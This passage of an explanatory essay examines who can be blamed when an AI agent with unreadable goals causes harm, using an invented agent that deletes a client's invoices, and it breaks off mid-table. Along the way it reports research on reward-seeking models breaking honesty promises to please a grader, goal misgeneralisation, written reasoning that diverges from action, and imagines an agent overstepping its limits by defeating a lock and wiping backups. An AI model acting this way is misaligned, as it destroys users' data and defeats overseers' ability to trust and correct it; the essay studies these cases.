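# Accountability for AI systems whose goals and internal states cannot be read

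## Systems whose goals cannot be read, and what blame normally requires

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, the people affected usually want an explanation, and often want someone to blame or someone to pay. Ordinary blame, and much of the law, depends on what a person knew and was trying to do. The training process that produces the AI systems now in wide use leaves no readable record of a system's knowledge or goals. Engineers can copy every number inside such a system and still be unable to identify which ones, if any, represent its goals. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers therefore disagree about whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for what the system does, who that would be, and what evidence could settle the matter.

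An invented case shows the difficulty. Someone at a firm tells an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, to free up storage. (Lawyers use "agent" differently, for a person who acts on behalf of another.) The agent deletes a client's invoices, causing a loss of $400,000. The firm's log contains the prompt (the written instruction), the tool calls (the commands the agent issued to other software) and some of the agent's chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action), but nothing labelled as a goal.

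Suppose the firm had used an older kind of program, a planner. Its programmer writes a line such as "goal = free 50 GB", then a procedure that considers possible sequences of deletions, predicts how much space each would free, and stops when one meets the goal. The line represents the outcome and also steers the search, so changing 50 to 5 would make the program delete less. A part or pattern inside a system that does both is a goal representation. Here it is also a labelled internal state, an internal value whose meaning the designers fixed and can read. If the planner had deleted the invoices, an investigator could open the source file and find that the programmer had set the wrong target or left invoices off the list of protected files.

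A trained neural network has no such line. It is a very large set of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusted little by little until the outputs scored well, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of the numbers. The words "free up storage" do appear in the prompt, but the prompt is an input, so it records only what the firm asked for and not what the system did with the request. The chain of thought is an output and may reveal more, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can act on a belief without putting it into words, and that its written reasoning often doesn't correspond cleanly to what it then does.

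### Why the training objective is not the system's goal

Developers write a training objective into the code, which is the score that the training procedure adjusts the system to raise. This objective cannot stand in for the missing line, because it describes how the developers arrived at the system's numbers and does not settle what the finished system pursues.

The standard demonstration uses a simple video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the coin experiment. In the default game, the agent starts at the left end of the level and the coin is always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin to the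 middle, the trained agent ran on to the end of the level and typically ignored it. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned identical scores during training, so the agent could not learn from its score which one was intended. After Shah and colleagues trained the agent with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level, it could find a coin anywhere. This remedy works when developers already know which two goals they need to distinguish.

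Even flawless training data would not settle what a system has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a system trained to answer questions using labels that are always correct. It may learn to give the correct answer or the answer the human engineer would give, and both policies are optimal on the training data. The training score can also reward the wrong behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

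Much larger systems show the same gap. Højmark and colleagues, who work at the safety lab Apollo Research and at OpenAI, wanted to know whether a language model was pursuing what its developers intended or the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The two kinds of model act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. So the researchers took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, trained two copies of each on synthetic documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, and compared how the copies behaved. In one test the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version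 broke it 40% and 24% of the time. None of these versions had gone through safety training, so the results do not describe a product that anyone uses, but they show that a developer can know the training score exactly and still have to run an experiment to learn what the model is pursuing.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives a simplified picture of a coding agent's training in which three different kinds of system could all reach the top score. One seeks the score itself, or something close to it. Another seeks an unrelated long-term end and scores well in order to keep its influence. The third is a patchwork of narrow habits that together produce good performance. In the invoice case, the agent might have learned to do what its users want, to make the storage figure fall, or to produce whatever an automatic checker accepts. On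 most training tasks, all three goals would have led to the same commands.

However, a system's training history is evidence about what it will pursue, much as a person's upbringing is evidence about their character. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and presents a method that predicts their behaviour from the pipeline with a good fit.

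### Absent, unreadable or shifting goals

"No one can read the system's goal" can describe three different situations, and arguments about accountability often slide from one to another.

Some systems have no goal representation to read. The roboticist Rodney Brooks deliberately built such machines and defended the design in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). His robots consisted of layers, each of which connected sensing directly to movement. One layer steered away from obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones. An observer would naturally say that the robot was exploring the room, but no part of the machine stored that goal for other parts to consult. In a later reply to critics who thought he rejected every kind of internal representation, Brooks allowed for partial models of the world and narrowed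 his claim to "I reject explicit representations of goals within the machine" (quoted in Jordanous, 2020, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*). The robots' behaviour could be explained even without a represented goal, because Brooks knew what each layer did and could have explained a collision layer by layer.

Training could produce something similar by accident. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a pattern inside a network that triggers a grabbing routine when rubbish appears near the centre of the camera's view. Training that rewards picking up rubbish will strengthen this pattern, whether or not anything in the network represents a clean floor. They use the word "motivations" only to predict an AI's behaviour, and explicitly decline to claim that the system contains any corresponding mechanism. If the invoice agent works like this, the deletion may have come from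 a habit of issuing delete commands for large, old files, with no aim behind it for any instrument to find.

Other systems may have a goal representation that nobody can yet read. In that case, there is a true answer to what the agent was pursuing, but investigators lack a method for finding it. Interpretability research aims to supply one by reading what a network represents from its internal activity. The o3 experiment suggests a case of this kind. The late version's behaviour changed so much with its beliefs about the grader that the model very probably represents the grader somewhere. But the researchers inferred this from how altered copies behaved, not from the model's internal activity.

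Whatever goals a model has may also shift with the prompt and the surrounding task, in which case "what does this model want?" has no single answer. Researchers disagree about how much this happens. Mazeika and colleagues had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and concluded that the models hold coherent values, more coherent in larger models. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, also used paired choices but placed each one inside a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. Over 1.2 million choices by five models, the broad ordering of outcomes held up. The rates at which a model traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Rewording the question had much less effect. In the country-ranking part of the study, Claude Sonnet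 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was also the most sensitive to context, so the effect may not fade as models improve. Choosing between two statements is quite different from taking an action such as deleting files, and the stable broad ordering is evidence for coherent values. Still, if an agent's priorities shift like this, an investigator can at best ask what it was pursuing at a particular step, given the text it had at the time.

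Some failures, finally, may serve no goal at all, whatever the system contains. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Variance's share of the total error is called "error-incoherence", which ranges from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when none is. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, this share rose as the models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisier trend, less consistent on the hardest ones. Because the measure concerns outcomes, a system with one steady goal could also score high if it executes badly. But if the storage agent, restarted from the same point,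 deleted the invoices in one run out of thirty, there might have been no purpose behind that run.

### "Explicit or implicit objectives" in the statute book

Some legal definitions of AI already cover systems with unstated objectives. California Civil Code section 1714.46, which limits the defences open to those who develop or use AI, defines AI as a system that works out how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". This definition, in subsection (a), is identical to the one in a 2024 bill, AB 2885, as a legislative committee proposed to amend it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *AB 2885* (2024) traces that text to the 2023 definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states. The OECD definition and the European Union's AI Act both contain the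 same phrase. According to Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), almost every legal definition of AI descends from one of four families, including the OECD's.

Several other bills in the same session of the California legislature instead defined AI by "human-defined objectives". That phrase fits the planner with its line of code, but it is a poor fit for an agent that runs past the coin its designers rewarded it for reaching.

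The meaning of "implicit" is less clear. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind courts, class a goal as explicit if a developer directly encodes it, for example as a cost function or a cumulative reward. Implicit objectives are those that one can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and they may arise from the training data. The guidelines also separate a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. These distinctions are sensible, but a cumulative reward is a training objective, and the coin experiment shows why it is risky to treat a training objective as the system's own. The California analysis goes further and assumes that AI systems "have discrete goals". Brooks's robots had none in that sense. The assumption does little harm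 in a definition that only settles which systems a statute covers, since a court can find that the storage agent is AI without naming its objective, but it does not help a client who needs to prove what the objective was.

### What blame requires

Accountability, liability and moral responsibility are different ways of answering for a harm. Accountability is an obligation to explain an outcome to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm, repair it or undergo punishment for it. Moral responsibility, as Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, is the relation between a person and an event that makes it appropriate to ask why the person acted as they did, and to blame or praise them depending on their reasons. The three do not always apply together. The firm may owe its client an explanation even if it did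 nothing wrong. It may also have to pay under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, even though nobody there deserves blame.

Blame usually requires an act, or a failure to act where there was a duty, that caused the outcome. Porter and colleagues suggest a generous test for causation, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The instruction to free up storage, the agent's permission to delete files and the way the developer trained the model could all pass this test, so causation alone does not identify who is to blame. Blame also requires control, meaning that the person acted voluntarily and without undue pressure, and a mental element. For moral responsibility, Porter and colleagues describe the mental element as a knowledge condition, which is met if the person was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably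 have foreseen the consequences. They add that the person must also have fallen short of a duty or of a standard that others could reasonably expect. On their account, which they call the standard view while noting dissenters, an AI system is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. The conditions therefore apply to people and institutions, above all the developer, who builds or trains the system, and the deployer, who puts it to use.

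Criminal lawyers call the mental element *mens rea*, and the best-known attempt to define it is the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. Its drafters were writing mainly for legislatures, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains, and wanted them to drop words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously", in favour of four defined states. The Code is not itself law. But England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show its influence, and New Jersey's *General requirements of culpability* (2022) follows it closely. As a rule, a person is guilty only if he or she was in the required state with respect to each material element of the offence. From most to least blameworthy, the states are these:

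| Mental state | What it means for a harmful result | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | A man throws a stone at his neighbour's window because he wants it broken |
| Knowingly | The person is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not it is welcome | A builder digs through a neighbour's hedge to reach a drain, sorry about the hedge but sure it will die |
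| Recklessly | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A driver reads messages at speed on a busy street, aware that someone may step out |
| Negligently | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | A cook leaves oil heating on the stove and goes out, without a thought of fire |

For recklessness and negligence the lapse must also be a gross one, measured against how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved.

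People most often miss the distinction between purpose and knowledge. In a teaching example from LawShelf, a woman plants a bomb on an aircraft to kill two of the hundred people aboard. She kills those two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly, because she did not want them to die but was sure they would. The same distinction separates a clerk who deletes invoices to hurt a client from one who deletes them to make room, fully aware of what they are. Knowledge of a fact does not require certainty. Awareness of a high probability that the fact exists is enough, unless the person actually believes it does not.

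Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all depend on what was in a person's mind. Negligence is mostly an objective standard, which compares the person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. But the Code also requires the court to consider the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the person. Some minor offences, and some that other statutes create, require none of these four states.

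None of these tests fits the storage agent itself. The Code defines an act as a "bodily movement" and a person as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. In the invoice case, a prosecutor would instead have to ask what the person who typed the instruction wanted, and whether that person, the firm or the developer knew that the agent might delete valuable records. The prompt in the log is fair evidence of what the person wanted, but the log contains no evidence of what the developer knew.

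## The view that no one can justly be blamed

Suppose an inquiry into the deleted invoices gets honest answers. The employee who typed the instruction wanted more space and had no wish to harm the client. Nobody at the firm knew that the agent would delete invoices, and neither did anyone at the company that developed it. Some philosophers hold that in a case like this there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame, however large the loss. They call this a responsibility gap, and the argument for it has three premises:

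1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if that person could foresee and control what caused it.
2. The people who make and use a learning system can neither foresee nor control its particular acts.
3. It is not fair to blame the system itself.

If all three are true, then some harms have a cause but no culprit.

### Two routes to the gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave this view its name. It begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to the operator by supplying a manual that describes what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down the house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

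A machine that keeps learning fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it can't predict what the lift will do at a given moment, because the lift has changed its own settings since delivery. The delay isn't a defect in the usual sense either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame the makers, and that a society unwilling to give up such machines would have to deal with the gap in its morals and laws.

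Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps the burden of guarding prisoners. Sparrow accepts that the programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers about this very risk, and an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts that the same holds for an officer who uses weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. He holds that a just war requires that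 someone can answer for each death, and concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

Matthias and Sparrow therefore defend the second premise on different grounds. Matthias requires only that nobody could predict or control the act, while Sparrow also requires the system to have something like ends of its own. He describes a middle region of beings, including child soldiers, who have "internal states that function as ends" but are not full moral agents. Below that region, anyone responsible for the outcome is a person who put the thing in a position to cause it. So under Sparrow's argument, any blame stays with people if the storage agent has only a habit of deleting large old files, but may be lifted from them if the agent contains a goal representation. An investigator who can't tell which kind of system it is won't know whether the argument applies.

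### What people could foresee

The first two premises are each plausible, but "foresee" means something different in each. Blame normally requires that a person could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. A driver who speeds past a school is to blame for hitting a child, even though he could not have said which child or when. Matthias shows only that the makers of learning systems cannot predict particular acts. He dismisses statistical prediction in a footnote, writing that if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. But people are often blamed for statistical risks. Sparrow's artillery officer, for example, is responsible for a stray shell even though he cannot know which one will stray.

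In the invoice case, the kind of harm was easy to foresee. Deleting files is the obvious way to free up storage, the agent had permission to delete them, and it could reach the invoices. Without knowing anything about the agent's goals, the firm could have narrowed that permission, asked for a list before any deletion, or kept a backup. Matthias's point about machines that change after delivery is also weaker here, because the numbers inside a language model usually stay fixed after release. The developer can therefore run the same system through thousands of storage jobs and count the bad deletions, though it can't test every customer's files and prompts.

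Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, gives Sparrow a related answer, arguing that the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute responsibility for what such weapons do. Firms also have chains of command, in which somebody approved the storage agent and somebody gave it access to the client's folder.

In one of Matthias's own examples, the designers foresaw the harm. He describes software that looks for cancer cells in biopsies where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, so they knew that some healthy patients would get a frightening diagnosis. If they escape blame, it is because they had a good reason to accept that risk, as people in medicine often do.

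A real gap remains in a narrower set of cases. If the firm had locked the invoice folder, tested the agent on copies and kept backups, and the agent had still got round the lock and wiped the backups by a method no competent engineer had thought of, then nobody would have fallen short of a reasonable standard. The second premise would be true in the sense that the first one needs. It is hard to say how common such cases are. Any given kind of failure should become harder to excuse over time, because firms can foresee failures they have already read about.

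### The argument in court

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) makes a legal version of the argument, based on the difficulty of proof. Lawyers can cross-examine people and read their emails, but they cannot do the same with a black box, a system whose decision-making people cannot follow. Bathaee thinks that American tests of intent will therefore rarely be useful against such systems. Some tests require that a person meant to bring about a forbidden effect, such as moving a market price. Others concern the person's grounds for acting. Still others, such as the requirement to prove discriminatory intent in a constitutional discrimination claim, can stop a case at the outset. An operator who didn't know what the system would do had no relevant intent, and the system's own reasons cannot be inspected. Bathaee argues that causation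 fails as well, because the usual test depends on what the defendant could reasonably have foreseen.

The argument about causation is hasty. The test, according to the treatise Bathaee cites, Dan Dobbs's *The Law of Torts*, is whether the defendant could foresee the *kind* of harm, and a firm can foresee lost records without understanding a neural network. The argument about intent is harder to answer, at least for claims that require purpose.

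Bathaee would still allow liability. When AI only assists a human decision, he would largely keep the current legal tests. When it acts alone, he would make liability depend on how transparent the system was, what limits people placed on it and how closely they watched it. If a storage agent could delete anything and nobody was watching it, that would count heavily against the firm.

### Blaming the system

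Sparrow defends the third premise with an argument about punishment. People could fine, restrain or destroy a robot, but he argues that this would punish the robot only if it suffered, and in a way that would leave us feeling we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), adds that blame requires states such as beliefs and intentions, and that a very capable program might have no parts that correspond to them.

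The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) gives a more general account in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*. He argues that language models statistically process the form of texts to do what people do by understanding their meaning. The notice for a later talk, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes the result as "a decoupling of successful agency from intelligence". Floridi suggests asking what kind of agents these systems are rather than whether they really think. On this view, the storage agent can carry out a task without any understanding that could make it guilty.

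That supports the third premise but not the second, because people can foresee what a mindless thing will do at least as well as what a clever one will. It also weakens Sparrow's argument for the gap, which requires the machine's choice to come between the people and the harm. It is harder to treat that "choice" as a reason to excuse anyone else if one denies that the machine has a mind.

Sparrow's middle region is supposed to meet this difficulty, since a child soldier makes choices without being fully responsible for them. But the law can hold an adult responsible for acting through a child. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a post from the technology-ethics institute IEET, gives the example of Grace, who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the crime is hers. The doctrine would also cover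 someone who used the storage agent to destroy a rival's records. It would not cover the employee who only wanted more space, because the employee, unlike Grace, did not intend the harm.

### Tracing the goal back to people

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that every machine-learning system begins with an objective that a person chose. Other people then select the training data, decide where to deploy the system, write the prompts, and supervise it afterwards or fail to. The output combines all these intentions, and a court must work out whose intention did most to shape it. Hilbert thinks the chain of responsibility would break only if a system replaced its objective with goals that no one could trace to any human input. He says no existing system can do this.

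This argument may assume what is in dispute. Hilbert defines a goal as what the objective function encodes, and by that definition every goal comes from a person. But the agent in the coin game learned to pursue a goal that nobody had given it, which was to run to the end of the level. Because it never rewrote its objective, it still does not meet Hilbert's condition for a break.

Hilbert gives two answers to goal misgeneralisation. The first is that unexpected behaviour can serve a goal that people did specify, as when a system resists being shut down because it could not then finish its task. He is right that this increases the responsibility of whoever set the task, but a misgeneralised goal is by definition different from the one intended, so this answer does not cover it. His second answer is that such behaviour results from human intentions interacting with the training environment.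 This is true as a claim about causes, but if a causal history is all that the chain requires, even a system that rewrote its own objective would not break it, since people would have built that system too. A chain of causes therefore never breaks and proves little about blame, while a chain of intentions has already been broken by goal misgeneralisation in a simple video game.

Most of Hilbert's practical advice still holds, because it does not depend on the chain. He grades each party's culpability by what it knew or should have known, and bases liability on whether deliberate decisions made a *category* of harm foreseeable. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker chooses the spread of results without choosing any one roll, and is responsible for the risks in that spread. The comparison overstates what developers know. Anyone can calculate that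 five sixes in a row has a 1 in 7,776 chance, whereas a developer can only estimate from tests how often an agent will delete invoices. Still, a developer who ran no such tests can be blamed on ordinary grounds. By 2021, researchers had described agents that learn the wrong goal, so a developer today can foresee that this might happen, even if not which wrong goal an agent will learn.

### Too many people to answer

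Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that words such as "autonomous" and "unexplainable" can mislead people assessing liability law. In her view, the main difficulty is that so many people are involved in the causal link between human conduct and the harm. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), bases a moral theory on a similar observation and concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap.

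Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability: other people can reasonably ask someone to account for what happened, and that person may owe them a reply. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that the driver's duty to avoid hitting anyone does not lapse when he tries and fails to meet it. It then requires the next best thing, which includes acknowledging his part and giving the family an account of it, even if he can say little more than that he took care.

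With AI, many people meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer's software speeds a car up when the sensors detect a brief gap in fog, and the owner has fitted tyres with less grip on wet roads. The car crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. The engineer and the owner are each answerable for the whole crash, because answerability does not divide into shares. A second engineer's faulty backup system would have caused the crash if it had come into play, but it never did, so that engineer is not answerable. In the invoice case, the answerable people would include the employee who typed the instruction, whoever granted the permission to delete, and the developer's engineers.

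Kiener acknowledges that this causes a practical problem, because nobody can call all these people to account and picking out a few would be arbitrary. In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) describe a type of liability gap in which several parties are liable but all escape by blaming one another. To the client, an abundance of responsible people could look much like a gap. Matthias now seems to put more weight on power than on unpredictability. He told The Irish Times (2023) that to close the gap, society has to take on large firms such as Apple and Google, and wealthy people whose money lets them disregard the rules.

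Kiener's argument also doesn't refute the original claim that no one can justly be blamed. The lorry driver is blameless by stipulation, so showing that he must answer to the family doesn't show that anyone is to blame. Matthias had defined responsibility broadly enough to include both having to explain oneself and being a fair target of resentment, and Kiener's reply, if it works, addresses only the first. Kiener thinks that may be enough. He argues that once people have a fair practice of answering to one another, defenders of the gap need to explain what blame would add.

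### Blame, payment and explanation

Danaher predicts that as robots cause more harm, people will look for someone who deserves to suffer for it, and often there will be no such person. He calls this the "retribution gap". In support, he cites experiments by Carlsmith and Darley in which people who claimed to favour deterrence still punished according to what they thought the offender deserved. He thinks punishment is deserved only for harm caused by intention, recklessness or gross negligence, not ordinary carelessness. Even where there is fault, it may be divided among so many team members that nobody's share matches the harm.

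Danaher concedes that a strict believer in retribution need not see any gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries about what people will do when their wish to punish goes unsatisfied. They may find a scapegoat, or companies may learn to build robots that draw blame away from the company. A study he cites found that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it acted more independently, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. If that holds generally, an agent that explains nothing could help the company that sells it avoid blame.

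The client may care more about the $400,000 than about blame. Danaher treats compensation as a separate and easier problem, which strict liability or an insurance fund could solve without a finding that anyone did wrong. Ulgen, in *A 'Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach' to Legal Responsibility for AI*, similarly distinguishes sanctions that punish from those that repair a loss or prevent another. So even if the three premises were true, they would not show that the client must bear the loss.

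Explaining why an agent acted as it did is also separate from deciding who is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish the culpability gap that Matthias described from gaps in accountability. The client would not learn why the agent chose the invoices from an insurer's cheque, or from Kiener's kind of answer, which can be as short as "I did my best". Hilbert regards opacity as a failure of evidence that the law can work around. He may be right about settling who pays, but the client would still not know what the agent was doing. Someone could blame the firm for giving the agent careless access without ever learning what the agent was pursuing, and researchers might one day read the agent's goal in full and find that nobody could have foreseen it.

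## The view that the AI's intent does not matter

A client who wants $400,000 back may not have to prove that anyone meant to delete the invoices. In much of private law, courts compare what people did with what they should have done, and some legal scholars think the law should treat AI the same way. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start with a loophole in rules on free speech, copyright and crime, which often make liability depend on the intention of whoever caused the harm. If AI programs have no intentions, a company could escape those rules by giving a program the work that an employee used to do.

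Ayres and Balkin, both professors at Yale Law School, would close the loophole by holding people, not the program, legally responsible. They regard AI as a technology that some people use and that affects others, so they would hold those who design, deploy, host or use it to objective standards of care and risk reduction.

### Agents with no mind

Ayres and Balkin rely on a comparison with the law of agency, in which one person, the principal, acts through another, the agent. A principal is liable for much of what an agent does on the principal's behalf, and also for training or supervising the agent badly. Under these rules, the firm in the invoice case would be liable for the deletion because the storage agent was doing the firm's work, and the developer could be liable for training the storage agent carelessly. Ayres and Balkin add that a company that hosts a program for others to use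 should be liable if a reasonable person would have known that the program might cause harm.

They argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a program. Contract law already works this way in places. Under a Connecticut statute they cite, electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. Similarly, a company that uses AI to manage someone's money as a fiduciary would owe the client's interests the same care as a human adviser would, which is the highest care the law demands.

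Ayres and Balkin borrow two techniques from existing law for rules that do mention intent. Courts sometimes ascribe an intention to a person or company, whatever anyone had in mind. Sometimes they ignore intention and judge conduct by an external standard, as in negligence. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, the people who design, maintain and implement a program would instead have to meet a standard of reasonableness.

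This is stricter than the treatment a person would get. Ayres and Balkin justify the difference by arguing that the main reason to consider a person's state of mind is to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the defendant understood the threatening nature of the messages. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that speakers who were unsure what was legal would otherwise censor themselves. A program has no political liberty to protect and does not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit, so Ayres and Balkin conclude that the reason for a subjective test does not apply to it.

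Their main example is defamation. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A language model asked to list someone's crimes may invent some, but Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with malice. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not research a story before producing it. Its designers would have to choose training material with care, filter harmful output, test the model, fix new problems and warn users, and a warning would not excuse a careless design. The intent of human users would still count. A user who prompts a model to produce defamatory claims about a public figure, without caring whether they are true, would have actual malice.

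In copyright law, they would let an AI company rely on fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying, only if it had taken reasonable steps to prevent infringement. These might include filters that block long matches with the training material. A court would then examine these precautions and would not have to compare every output with every original.

Ayres and Balkin support ascribed intention with a rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, but that rule applies to an actor who *knows* that a result is certain or substantially certain. A court must therefore first find that the actor had this knowledge, much as it must for "knowingly" in the Model Penal Code, so the rule cannot be used to ascribe intention to a program that knows nothing. Presuming intent from foreseeability alone would require a new rule.

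The argument from liberty also leaves out the companies. A developer that has to pay for careless falsehoods about senators may train its model to avoid discussing senators, even when its answers would be true. Ayres and Balkin consider the people who want to hear such answers, but reply that the law doesn't protect a speaker who defames with actual malice merely because listeners are interested. American law does protect careless falsehoods about public figures, however, and they don't explain in their reply why those falsehoods should lose protection when a model produces them.

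Neither problem affects the invoice client much. Some legal claims do still require intent, but the client's most likely ones never did.

### Negligence and its arithmetic

The most familiar of these claims is negligence. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the claimant harm. Developers' main duties are to make reliable software and to give users adequate instructions. A deployer's duty depends on its relationship with the victim. A doctor who uses an AI tool, for example, owes patients the same care as any other doctor.

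American judges sometimes explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand considered the owner's responsibility for a barge that had broken loose. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss and L is its size. If the precaution reduces the risk without removing it, P is the amount by which the probability falls.

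Suppose the firm could have added a confirmation step, in which the agent lists the files it is about to delete and waits for an employee to approve them. The step costs $3,000 a year in staff time and cuts the yearly chance of the $400,000 loss from 2% to 0.2%.

- Expected yearly loss without the step: 0.02 × $400,000 = $8,000
- Expected yearly loss with the step: 0.002 × $400,000 = $800
- Saving: $7,200

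The firm could have avoided $7,200 of expected loss for $3,000, so leaving out the step was negligent. The client can also use these figures to help prove causation. If the step would have prevented nine in ten such losses, it would more likely than not have prevented this one.

The result of the calculation depends only on the 2% and the $400,000, so it is the same whether the agent was trying to please its user, was trying to reduce the storage figure, or had no aim at all.

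The formula also limits what the firm has to do. With the confirmation step in place, the remaining expected loss is $800 a year, so the firm does not have to pay $1,000 a year for another safeguard, even one that would remove the risk. If the employee checked the list carefully and the invoices disappeared anyway, the client would have no claim in negligence.

Real cases rarely have such exact numbers, and even a measured error rate needs interpretation. Herbosch gives the example of software that reads medical scans, where missing a tumour is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Similarly, a storage agent wastes a little space if it keeps a useless file, but deleting a valuable one can cost $400,000. So an agent that makes the right choice for 99.9% of files may still be carelessly made if the files it gets wrong are the valuable ones. But an agent that asked about every file would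 save no work. Herbosch adds that a developer is not negligent merely because a competitor's system performs better, and that at some point the cost of more training exceeds the benefit.

Compensation can also depend on the kind of loss. According to Herbosch, negligence law sometimes denies compensation for purely economic loss, which is money lost without personal injury or property damage, and American product liability law consistently denies it. If a court classified the loss from the invoices as purely economic, the client might have to rely on its contract with the firm.

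### When nobody knows the odds

This whole calculation depends on the 2%. Someone must have counted bad deletions in tests or past jobs and assumed that future jobs would be similar. That assumption failed for the agent in the coin game as soon as researchers moved the coin.

Suppose the storage agent has learned to lower the storage figure. In tests on disks full of old installers and duplicate photographs, it deletes those files and does well. On a disk that contains only business records, the chance of a bad deletion could be 2% or 90%. If nobody knows what the agent is pursuing, nobody can say which untested situations are dangerous, and the formula makes a guess look precise. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) argues that if a machine's harmful behaviour is typically unforeseeable, it will be hard to identify any careless human conduct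 behind it.

One reply is that a court needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the threshold at which the result changes, not its exact value. If the confirmation step removes nine-tenths of the risk, whatever the risk is, that threshold is a yearly chance of about 0.83%.

| Yearly chance of loss without the step | Chance with the step | Expected saving | Is omitting the $3,000 step negligent? |
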